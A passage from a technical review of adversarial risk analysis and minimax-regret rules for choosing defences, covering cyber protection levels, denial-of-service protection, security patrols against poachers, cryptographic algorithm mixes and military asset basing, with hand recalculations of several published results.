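The right-hand side is the utility of staying away. The left-hand side rises above 1 as r grows, so each level has a value of r above which the Attacker attacks.

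| Level | Cost (€ million) | Chance that an attack succeeds | Defender's expected utility, no attack | Defender's expected utility, attack | The Attacker attacks if r is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.11 | −5.37 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −1.13 | −4.61 | 0.058 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.15 | −1.15 | −3.82 | 0.325 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −1.17 | −2.99 | 0.657 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −1.20 | −2.12 | 1.153 |
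| 9 | 0.50 | 0.01 | −1.22 | −1.41 | 2.14 |

For every r from 0 to 2, the best defence is the cheapest level at which the Attacker does not attack, so the best level changes four times as r rises.

| Range of r | Best level | Share of Attackers if r is uniform | Regret of level 8 | Regret of level 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.058 | 5 | 3% | 0.070 | 0.094 |
| 0.058 to 0.325 | 6 | 13% | 0.047 | 0.071 |
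| 0.325 to 0.657 | 7 | 17% | 0.024 | 0.048 |
| 0.657 to 1.153 | 8 | 25% | 0 | 0.024 |
| 1.153 to 2 | 9 | 42% | 0.900 | 0 |

These shares match the published ones almost exactly. Naveiro Flores's chart also shows a few Attackers against whom level 4 is best. That can't happen with the original beliefs, but it can when a sampled Attacker is unusually pessimistic about an attack on level 4.

The maximum regret of level 8 is 0.900. This is 42.4% of level 8's expected utility under attack, −2.12, so the published percentage evidently uses that utility as its base. The same regret is 74% of the best available expected utility, −1.22. The match with the published percentage also shows that the published test used the standard definition of maximum regret. The printed formula would give 3.41 with the original Attacker's responses when level 5 is the rival.

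Ekin and colleagues write that large variations in optimal expected utility occurred 33% of the time, but this does not match a hand calculation, in which level 8 loses 0.900 against 42% of Attackers and at most 0.070 against the rest.

Both percentages depend on the utility function's arbitrary zero, so certainty equivalents are easier to judge. The Defender considers level 8 under attack as bad as a sure cost of €1.88 million, while level 9 costs €0.50 million if the Attacker stays away. The maximum regret of level 8 is therefore about €1.4 million. For level 9 it is €0.2 million, the most that level can cost above a cheaper one that would have been enough.

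Most of the gap between levels 8 and 9 comes from the Defender's aversion to risk. Under attack, level 8 costs €0.80 million on average, only €0.30 million more than level 9. With a tolerance of €0.5 million, a risk-neutral Defender could keep level 8, but the risk-averse Defender in the example could not.

Level 8's maximum regret also depends on whether the Defender finds the worst Attackers believable. At r = 1.153, the Attacker is indifferent between doing nothing and a gamble with a 5% chance of gaining €1.97 million and a 95% chance of losing €0.53 million. That gamble loses about €0.4 million on average. A Defender who can't imagine a hacker taking it has reason to set the upper limit of r below 1.153, which lowers level 8's maximum regret to 0.070.

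### Frequencies and the maximum

The published frequencies depend on drawing r uniformly. If r were instead drawn from a triangular distribution between 0 and 2 with its peak at 1, level 8 would be best against 43% of Attackers, level 9 against 36% and level 7 against 16%. Level 8 would then look like the safest choice, but its maximum regret would still be 0.900.

How often a decision is wrong is a poor guide to how much it loses, even when the distribution of r is right. With r uniform, level 9 is the wrong choice against 58% of Attackers, but its regret is never more than 0.094. Its average regret is 0.026, compared with 0.39 for level 8.

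The maximum regret changes only with the limits. If r can't exceed 1.1, the maximum is 0.070 for level 8 and 0.094 for level 9. If r can go up to 1.2, the maximum for level 8 rises to 0.900, though only 4% of uniformly sampled Attackers would reveal it. A sample of 59 would include none of those Attackers about one time in ten.

The limits on the Attacker's beliefs also matter. Ekin and colleagues drew these beliefs from beta distributions, which allow any probability between 0 and 1 but almost always give values close to the original ones. If every allowed probability counts, the class includes an Attacker who would attack a site protected at level 8 but leave an unprotected site alone. Against that Attacker, the best defence is level 0, and level 8 has a regret of 1.10. Level 9 has a regret of 0.39 against a similar Attacker who attacks level 9 instead. A sample of 10,000 is unlikely to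 contain either Attacker. As in the shipment example, a Defender who finds such Attackers absurd can exclude them, here by requiring the Attacker to believe that stronger protection never makes an attack more likely to succeed.

### The ARA defence and a second test

After rejecting level 8, Ekin and colleagues used adversarial risk analysis, keeping r uniform between 0 and 2 and giving the Attacker's beliefs a wider spread around the original probabilities. The resulting defence is level 9. By numerical integration, about 40% of Attackers in this distribution would attack level 8 and about 4% would attack level 9, which gives expected utilities of roughly −1.56 and −1.23 respectively.

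They then divided both parameters of each beta distribution by 100, which made the Defender far less sure of the Attacker's beliefs and increased the variances more than fiftyfold. Level 9 remained the best choice, but by the same integration its lead over level 8 shrinks from about 0.33 to 0.10. In the wider distribution, most Attackers are nearly certain that an attack on level 8 would fail, and only about 13% would try one.

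This rerun uses only one alternative distribution, so it is a much less demanding test than a search over a whole class. Ekin and colleagues describe a maximum regret test over classes of distributions, but they don't carry it out for this example.

A short calculation supports the conclusion anyway. If nobody attacks level 9, level 8 is better only when its chance of being attacked is below 2.6%. If every Attacker attacked level 9, level 8 would still be better only when its own chance of being attacked was below 23%. If the Attacker's beliefs stay at their original values, level 9's regret can't exceed 0.094 under any distribution of r between 0 and 2, because that is its maximum regret against individual Attackers.

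### Protection against denial-of-service attacks

Ekin and colleagues also applied their method to a larger problem, simplified from an earlier case study, about distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which many computers flood a website with traffic until it stops working. An organization can subscribe to a cloud service that absorbs such traffic, choosing from 40 levels of protection between 0 and 195 gigabits per second (gbps). Its only competitor decides on how many days, from 0 to 30, to attempt an attack.

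The competitor rents a platform that sends about 5 Gbps on average. An attempt succeeds if its traffic exceeds the protection, taking the site down for about 4 hours. The organization would lose its entire market share, worth €1.5 million, to the competitor after five to eight days of downtime. Attacking costs the competitor €792 a day. Each attempt has a 0.2% chance of detection, which would cost the competitor about €2.4 million. The organization is unsure how much the competitor likes risk, how long it expects outages to last and how quickly it expects customers to leave.

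The table sets the published forecast beside some rough calculations from these figures.

| Protection | Chance that one attempt succeeds | Average downtime from 30 attempts | Average loss from 30 attempts | Published forecast of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 120 hours | €1.2 million | 30 days |
| 5 gbps | 44% | 53 hours | €540,000 | Little different |
| 10 gbps | 2.9% | 3.5 hours | €36,000 | A mixture of long and short attacks |
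| 15 gbps | 0.09% | 0.1 hours | €1,000 | None |

The forecast is least certain at 10 gbps. At that level, a 30-day attack would gain the competitor about €36,000 on average, against about €24,000 in fees and €140,000 in expected detection costs. A risk-neutral competitor would not attack for even one day. The Defender assumes that this competitor is strongly risk-seeking, and small differences in the assumed inputs change the competitor's best attack from a short one to a long one.

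The ARA defence is 15 gbps, the cheapest plan forecast to prevent an attack. Expected utility is nearly flat above that level, because the more expensive plans also prevent an attack and cost only a little more. An extra €10,000 lowers the Defender's utility by only about 0.002. The first set of draws showed no clear peak, so Ekin and colleagues raised the power H until the chain settled on 15. They describe the organization as risk averse, but the utility function they print is slightly risk-seeking.

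Ekin and colleagues point out that the draws also serve as a sensitivity analysis without extra computation, since they show which defences have nearly the same expected utility. The Defender could then pick a slightly more expensive plan for safety. But the draws all use one distribution of Attackers, so they don't show how much choosing 15 gbps would lose if that distribution were wrong, and Ekin and colleagues report no regret test for this case.

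The figures above do allow a rough bound on the regret of choosing 15 gbps. If the forecast is wrong and the competitor attacks for all 30 days despite the protection, the organization loses about €1,000 on average. If the competitor would never attack, even without the protection, the organization has wasted the price of the subscription. So whatever the competitor wants or believes, the regret can't be much more than the subscription price plus €1,000. Level 8 in the earlier example is also the cheapest defence that deters the expected Attacker, but there one attack in 20 would succeed and destroy the organization.

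The bound depends on the Defender's estimate of the competitor's equipment. If the competitor could send 20 gbps, every attempt would get through 15 gbps of protection, and the loss would again be about €1.2 million. A test that varies only the Attacker's utilities and beliefs leaves that estimate unchanged. A reviewer would learn more about this defence by varying the strength of the attack than by sampling thousands of competitors with different attitudes to risk.

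### Games with several moves

By 2025 researchers had extended the method from one move per side to any number of moves. Their example is a disinformation campaign during a pandemic. The defending country first decides how much to spend on countering disinformation. The attacking country invests in tools, such as more convincing bots, and then chooses how hard to attack, knowing what the defending country has spent. The defending country may or may not recognize the attack before it chooses a response, such as an advertising campaign. The result is the number of people misled, and those people are more likely to become infected.

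The method works backward from the last decision. Each step uses one chain to handle one decision and the uncertain events that the analyst must average over first. The example has four decisions across the two sides, so it needs four steps. The Attacker's two steps produce the forecasts that the Defender's steps use.

When decisions can take any value in a range, the analyst can't solve the last stage for every possible history. Instead, the analyst solves it for a limited number of histories, fits a regression to the resulting expected utilities, and uses the fitted values in the earlier stages.

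This makes a maximum regret test harder in two ways. First, the Defender now chooses a plan, with an initial amount to spend and a response to each situation that could follow. A different distribution of Attackers changes the forecast at every stage, so the analyst has to solve the whole game again and compare complete plans. Second, the regression adds an error to the expected utility of every plan, which can inflate the regret just as simulation noise does. The remedy is again to run a new simulation of the chosen plan and its best rival, this time from start to finish and without the regression.

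## Choosing a defence by dominance or minimax regret, 2014 to 2026

The three-stage procedure of Ríos Insua and colleagues uses minimax regret only when the Defender's chosen defence keeps failing the test and the Defender can't learn more about the Attacker. Other researchers treat the Attacker's inputs as imprecise from the start. Some discard the defences that the available information rules out, and others search directly for the plan with the smallest maximum regret.

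### Ruling out attacks and defences

Specifying the Attacker's decision problem exactly is often the hardest part of adversarial risk analysis. In *Adversarial risk analysis under partial information*, Roponen, Ríos Insua and Salo (2020) developed ways to narrow down the Attacker's likely actions without an exact specification, using stochastic dominance and decision rules. Their methods also allow for incomplete information about the beliefs and preferences of every party, including the Defender.

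One action stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of result, and more likely to reach at least one. Anyone who prefers more to less will prefer the dominant action, whatever their attitude to risk. The analyst can therefore rule out dominated attacks while knowing very little about the Attacker's utilities.

Suppose an intruder at the owner's site can try the back door or the front door, or stay away. If a break-in succeeds, the intruder gains 40 and the owner loses 100. If it fails, the intruder loses 20. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.6 at the back door and 0.4 at the front. Reinforcing a door lowers the probability of success there to 0.1 and costs the owner 5. The intruder knows these probabilities.

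If neither door is reinforced, the back door dominates the front for the intruder, because the possible results are the same and success is more likely. Reinforcing only the front door doesn't change this, so the intruder still uses the back door and the owner always wastes 5. Doing nothing therefore dominates reinforcing only the front door. An owner who hadn't analysed the intruder's choice would have kept this option, since it is the best defence against someone who uses the front door.

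Three defences remain. The table gives the owner's average cost for intruders who differ in how likely success must be before they attack.

| The intruder attacks if the chance of success is above | Do nothing | Reinforce the back | Reinforce both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A figure over 0.6 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| A figure between 0.4 and 0.6 | 60 | 5 | 10 |
| A figure between 0.1 and 0.4 | 60 | 45 | 10 |
| A figure under 0.1 | 60 | 45 | 20 |
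| **Maximum regret** | **55** | **35** | **10** |

Each defence is the best one against some intruder, so dominance cannot narrow the choice further and the owner needs a decision rule. The owner could assume that the intruder maximizes average gain. Such an intruder attacks when the chance of success is above 1/3, which puts him in the third row, where reinforcing both doors is best. The owner could instead apply minimax regret to the defences, which also favors reinforcing both.

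Dominance depended only on which door the intruder believed was easier, not on the exact probabilities. If he wrongly believed it was the front door, reinforcing that door could be worthwhile.

Roponen and colleagues illustrate their methods with a military case in which a Defender wants to protect a supply company from an Attacker who uses unmanned aircraft to watch the area and find targets for artillery. Dominance suits this kind of problem because the Defender can be sure that the Attacker wants to find the company, even if the Defender does not know how many aircraft the Attacker would give up to do so. Eliminating dominated attacks also reduces the simulation needed to forecast the Attacker's choice.

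### Guarding targets when the Attacker's payoffs are unknown

Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2014), in *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty*, made minimax regret the objective. In a Stackelberg security game, the Defender has fewer guards than targets and commits to a random schedule that covers target t with probability x_t. The Attacker learns these probabilities, but not where the guards will be on the day, and attacks one target. The expected payoffs from an attack on target t are

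Attacker: R_t × (1 − x_t) + P_t × x_t

Defender: r_t × x_t + s_t × (1 − x_t)

Here R_t is the Attacker's reward if the target is unguarded and P_t his penalty if it is guarded. The Defender gets r_t if the target is guarded and the lower amount s_t if it isn't. The Defender knows r_t and s_t exactly, but only an interval for each R_t and P_t. If several targets are equally good for the Attacker, he is assumed to pick the one that is best for the Defender.

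Their example has three targets and one guard. The Attacker's reward at every target is between 0 and 10, and his penalty is between −4 and 0.

| Target | Defender's payoff if guarded | Defender's payoff if unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −6 | −7 |
| 2 | 5 | −6 |
| 3 | 3 | −5 |

Under maximin, the worst-case rule, the Defender guards target 1 all the time, because the Defender could otherwise lose more than 6 in an attack there. A guard makes the least difference at target 1, and this plan leaves the other two targets open. Its maximum regret is 11, reached when the Attacker wants only target 2 and doesn't mind getting caught. He attacks target 2 whatever the Defender does, so a Defender who knew this would guard it and get 5 instead of −6.

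Nguyen and colleagues report that the minimax regret plan guards the three targets 34%, 44% and 22% of the time, with a maximum regret of 6.2. A hand calculation from their definitions gives about 7.9. One possible Attacker has a reward of 2.2 and a penalty of −4 at target 1, a reward of 0.1 and no penalty at target 2, and a reward of 0 and a penalty of −4 at target 3. Under the published plan he slightly prefers target 1, and the Defender gets −6.66. If the Defender instead guarded target 1 37% of the time and target 2 the other 63%, he would switch to target 2, and the Defender would get 0.93. The difference is a regret of 7.6, and Attackers even closer to indifference raise it to 7.9.

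| Share of time at targets 1, 2 and 3 | Worst payoff | Maximum regret, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% (maximin) | −6 | 11 |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | −7 | 12 |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | −7 | 12 |
| 34%, 44%, 22% (published) | −6.66 | 7.9 |
| 44%, 39%, 17% | −6.56 | 6.8 |

Even after the correction, every fixed post has a much larger maximum regret than a good random schedule. A guard who is always in one place leaves the other targets unprotected, and regret is greatest when the Attacker goes to one of them. Splitting the guard's time gives each target some protection and so lowers the maximum regret. The site owner with many identical sites lowered maximum regret in the same way, by leaving 23% of them unprotected, but the worst case fell slightly, from −6 to −6.56.

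### Finding the plan and asking useful questions

There are infinitely many possible Attackers and schedules, so a computer can't check them all. Nguyen and colleagues' algorithm starts with a sample of Attackers and finds the schedule with the smallest maximum regret against that sample. This regret is a lower bound on the smallest maximum regret against all possible Attackers. The algorithm then searches for the Attacker who causes that schedule the most regret, which gives an upper bound, and adds him to the sample. It repeats these steps until the two bounds meet.

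They tested the method on random games with eight guards and intervals of width 2, or roughly 30% uncertainty. A game with 50 targets took about 10 minutes. With 20 targets, 9 rounds got within 5% of the best possible maximum regret. On games with 100 targets, the search for the worst Attacker ran about 100 times as fast as one general-purpose solver, and its results were at most 1% lower on average. Because that search is approximate, the upper bound can be too low, so it makes sense to check the final plan with a separate search.

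If the smallest maximum regret is still too large, the Defender can pay an expert to narrow the intervals. In the scheme Nguyen and colleagues propose, the Defender asks about one target at a time, checking whether the Attacker's reward and penalty there are above the midpoints of their intervals. Each answer halves both intervals for that target. The Defender stops asking when the maximum regret is acceptable or the budget runs out.

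Halving intervals doesn't always reduce maximum regret. In the three-target example, if the expert says that every reward is below 5 and every penalty is above −2, the maximum regret of every schedule stays the same, because halving all of an Attacker's payoffs doesn't change what he attacks. But learning that the Attacker has no interest in target 1 would cut the smallest possible maximum regret from 6.7 to 4.6.

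They therefore compared several ways to pick the next question. For each target, the most thorough method averages the reduction in maximum regret over the four possible answers. It worked best in games with five targets, but took about 20 times as long as the others and was unusable with 20 targets. A quicker method assumes that the answer will rule out the payoffs currently causing the largest regret, and asks about the target where this would help most. With 20 targets, it reduced maximum regret significantly faster than random questions and took only 8% longer.

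### Patrols against poachers

These schedules assume an Attacker who always picks his best target. In 2015 Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues tested that assumption in *Making the most of Our Regrets*, using 2,352 poaching attacks recorded in 2012 in Queen Elizabeth National Park, Uganda. They divided the park into 2,423 squares of one square kilometer, fitted models of the poachers to 80% of the attacks, and used these to predict the other 20%.

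The model that did best gives each square a score and makes the probability of an attack there proportional to e^score:

score = w₁ × (patrol coverage) + w₂ × (reward) + w₃ × (penalty) + w₄ × (distance)

The reward is the density of animals, and the distance is from the nearest of ten entry points. Accuracy was measured by the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen attacked square above a randomly chosen unattacked one. Guessing would score 0.5. This model scored 0.73, and 0.67 without distance. The model of a perfectly rational poacher predicted very badly. Rios and Rios Insua's objection to such forecasts is weaker for a record of many poachers, who can differ in what they know and want.

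The ARROW algorithm finds the minimax regret patrol against this kind of poacher when the payoffs of both sides are uncertain. In a two-target example, the poacher gains between 2 and 3 from a successful attack on target 1 and loses at most 2 if caught there. At target 2 he gains between 5 and 7 if he succeeds and loses 9 or 10 if caught. The game is zero-sum. The minimax regret patrol covers target 1 for 35% of the time and target 2 for 65%.

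The worst case for this patrol is a poacher whose payoff is 3 at target 1 and 5 at target 2 if he escapes, and 0 and −10 if he is caught. He attacks target 1 about 73% of the time, and the Defender's average payoff is −0.14. If the Defender raised the coverage of target 1 to 48%, the poacher would attack it about 17% of the time, and the Defender's average payoff would rise to 2.06. The maximum regret is the difference between the two averages, 2.20.

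Nguyen and colleagues then compared ARROW's patrols with those the rangers had actually made. They took ten random sets of 50 squares and treated the animal density in each square as uncertain, with intervals of width 5 and then 10. ARROW's patrols had a significantly smaller maximum regret in both cases. The comparison favours ARROW, because ARROW minimizes maximum regret under the same poacher model used for scoring, whereas the rangers were not trying to minimize it. The result is therefore not evidence that ARROW's patrols would have caught more poachers.

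For parks with too few records to fit a model, a faster version assumes a perfectly rational poacher. It solved games with 800 targets in 53 seconds on average. In simulations where the poachers followed the fitted model, both its patrols and maximin patrols had a much larger maximum regret than ARROW's.

The paper also uses regret to plan drone flights. Each flight surveys a path of three squares and halves the uncertainty about them. On a grid of 25 squares, choosing paths by how much each square contributed to the current maximum regret reduced that regret significantly more over five flights than choosing paths at random.

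### An attacker with an unknown budget

Kouam, Rass and colleagues (2026), in *A Stackelberg Model for Hybridization in Cryptography*, compare worst-case and regret rules for an organization that protects its data with a random mix of cryptographic algorithms. The Attacker sees which algorithm is in use and buys methods of breaking it, up to a budget k that the organization doesn't know. The organization's payoff from an algorithm is the value the algorithm protects, reduced by the Attacker's chance of success and by running costs, plus a small bonus for resistance to quantum computers. The mix must stay within limits on cost, memory and delay, and on how much it relies on any one family of algorithms.

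They considered budgets of 11, 15, 20, 25 and 30. A larger budget never helps the organization, so the worst-case plan is the best plan for a budget of 30. Their published payoffs allow a direct comparison of that plan with the minimax regret plan.

| Attacker's budget | Best possible payoff | Worst-case plan | Minimax regret plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 70.2 | 43.9 | 66.9 |
| 15 | 54.1 | 43.9 | 50.8 |
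| 20 | 54.0 | 43.9 | 50.8 |
| 25 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 15.8 |
| 30 | 19.1 | 19.1 | 15.8 |
| **Maximum regret** | | **26.3** | **3.3** |

The plans differ mainly in how much they use two algorithms that are safe only against an Attacker with a small budget. ML-KEM-768, a key-exchange method designed to resist quantum computers, is worth 106 to the organization until the Attacker can afford a timing attack that costs 20.8, and −18 after that. AES-256, a standard cipher, falls from 94 to about −1 once the Attacker can afford an attack that costs 12. The worst-case plan uses ML-KEM-768 for 20% of the mix and leaves out AES-256. The regret plan uses ML-KEM-768 for 28% and AES-256 for 17%.

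Compared with the worst-case plan, the regret plan does 3.3 worse against a rich Attacker and between 6.9 and 23 better against a poorer one. The worst-case plan therefore does better on average only if the organization thinks a budget of 25 or more is at least 68% likely. Kouam and colleagues also found that the regret plan's probability of a breach was at most 0.05 above that of the best plan for the actual budget, while the worst-case plan's was up to 0.23 above.

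The printed formula for the regret objective reverses its two terms, but the linear program the authors solve has them in the right order. A more serious problem is that the algorithms cannot replace one another. Both plans give 40% of the mix to SHA-256, a hash function, which cannot encrypt a message. The authors also estimated many of the attack costs and success rates themselves. The example is good evidence of how the two rules behave, but the mix is unsuitable for deployment.

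### Whether regret rules protect enough

Nguyen and Kouam and their colleagues present minimax regret as a cure for excessive caution. Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, argue that the guarantee it gives can be too weak to be useful. They study decisions based on forecasts, such as those from machine learning, that are usually accurate but have no reliable limit on their error. To be safe, a worst-case rule must allow for enormous errors, which weakens its guarantee.

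Their objection to regret uses the example of a business that must place a hub to serve customers whose locations it can only forecast. The cost is the average squared distance from the hub to a customer, so the regret is the squared distance from the hub to the customers' true average location. It does not depend on how widely the customers are spread, just as posterior regret did not depend on the variances. The minimax regret rule therefore puts the hub at the center of all the average locations that the class allows.

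In their example, that hub was worse than one placed by trusting the forecast completely. It cost more if the forecast was right, and its worst-case cost was higher at every size of error. The regret rule still achieves the smallest maximum regret, but a decision maker who also expects it to limit the worst-case cost may be less protected than if they had taken no precaution.

They propose controlling a different quantity, which they call adversarial regret. For errors of size up to γ, it is

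adversarial regret of d = (worst cost of d) − (lowest worst cost that any action achieves)

An action's adversarial regret is its worst-case cost minus the lowest worst-case cost of any action, when the forecast can be wrong by up to γ. The new rule picks the action that keeps this regret small for every γ, so nobody has to decide in advance how wrong the forecast could be. Suppose the site owner's nominal probability is 0.08, the loss L is 100, protection costs 10 whether or not the event happens, and the error in the probability could be anything up to 0.12. Going without protection then has a worst-case expected cost of 8 + 100γ. The adversarial regret of protecting is 2 if the forecast is exact and falls to zero at γ = 0.02, while that of going without rises to 10 at γ = 0.12. The rule therefore favors protection. Ordinary maximum regret over the same range of probabilities, 0 to 0.20,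 is 10 for both actions, because protection would waste its whole price if the event could never happen, and going without would cost 10 more than protection if the probability were 0.20. Adversarial regret leaves out the wasted price, so the new rule is closer to a worst-case rule than its name suggests.

Kurtz and van Parys tested several rules on a purchasing problem in which a buyer must meet a requirement from 50 items without knowing their prices. They scored each plan on price lists that the rules had not used and averaged the results over 25 cases. When prices followed a normal distribution, their rule gave the best compromise between average and worst cost. The regret rule left the nominal plan unchanged when it allowed for small errors, and did badly on both measures when it allowed for larger ones. The worst-case rule did well only when it allowed for errors so small that its guarantee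 covered none of the past price lists.

The ranking was less clear when prices had rare extreme values. The worst-case and regret rules then had some of the lowest worst costs, though their averages were poor, and some versions of the new rule had higher worst costs than most of its competitors. The regret rule was at a disadvantage throughout because its exact version is too hard to compute, so it was checked only against past price lists. None of these tests involved an opponent.

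### Caution against an opponent who is watching

*Posture and Sustainment Optimization Under Adversarial Uncertainty* (Norris, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates a planner who assigns 20 military assets, such as aircraft and fuel, to five bases before a conflict starts. The ordinary plan uses a prior over threat scenarios. The enemy sees the placement with some probability, and the more he sees, the more he shifts toward scenarios that hit the occupied bases. To make the cautious plan, the planner allows for this shift by adjusting the placement, updating the scenarios and repeating until the placement stops changing.

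They scored both plans by an efficiency measure that combines readiness, geographic coverage and cost. Their "regret" is the cautious plan's score minus the ordinary plan's, so a positive figure means that caution helped. The table gives the scores when the enemy sees everything.

| Prior over threats | Ordinary plan | Cautious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Equal threat at every base | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| Threat concentrated on the most valuable base | 0.065 | 0.027 |
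| Threat to the two most valuable bases | 0.065 | 0.026 |
| Deceptive: 95% no threat, 5% severe attack on the most valuable base | 0.022 | 0.058 |

The cautious plan did better than the ordinary plan only under the deceptive prior, which encourages the ordinary planner to put everything at the base the enemy will attack. Under that prior, it did better even against an enemy who saw only a quarter of the time, scoring 0.060 against the ordinary plan's 0.052. Under the other priors, the ordinary plan either already avoided this danger or faced none.

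The losses in the second and third rows are as large as the gain in the fourth. Across all conditions tested, the cautious plan falls short of the ordinary one by up to 0.039, and the ordinary plan falls short of the cautious one by up to 0.035. Norris and colleagues attribute the losses to their algorithm, which cycled when the enemy saw everything. Against enemies who see at most three quarters of the time, the cautious plan is never more than 0.0001 behind, while the ordinary plan is up to 0.024 behind. The case for the cautious plan therefore depends on fixing the algorithm as well as on the prior.

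A further test varied how strongly the planner assumed that threats would concentrate on valuable bases. At the strongest setting, the worst-case readiness score rose by 18%, from 0.261 to 0.309, and the average strategic value of the chosen bases fell by 10.7%. The paper recommends a middle setting and says it captures most of the gain for a 2.1% loss of value. However, the paper reports a readiness score of 0.271 at that setting, which is only about a fifth of the gain.

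They also compared the cautious plan with simpler rules in two regions, scoring each by its readiness in the worst of 50 new attack scenarios. The maximin rule scored highest in both, with 0.338 in the Indo-Pacific and 0.337 in Europe. The cautious plan scored 0.320 and 0.312, slightly below the 0.324 and 0.327 of a planner that averaged the threats. A worst-case score favors maximin, but these results give no reason to prefer the cautious plan to averaging. They argue for the cautious plan because it is stable. When they changed the scenario weights by up to 30%, it kept every Indo-Pacific asset in place, while the averaging planner moved 10% of them, but in Europe the averaging planner moved none and the cautious plan moved about 5%.
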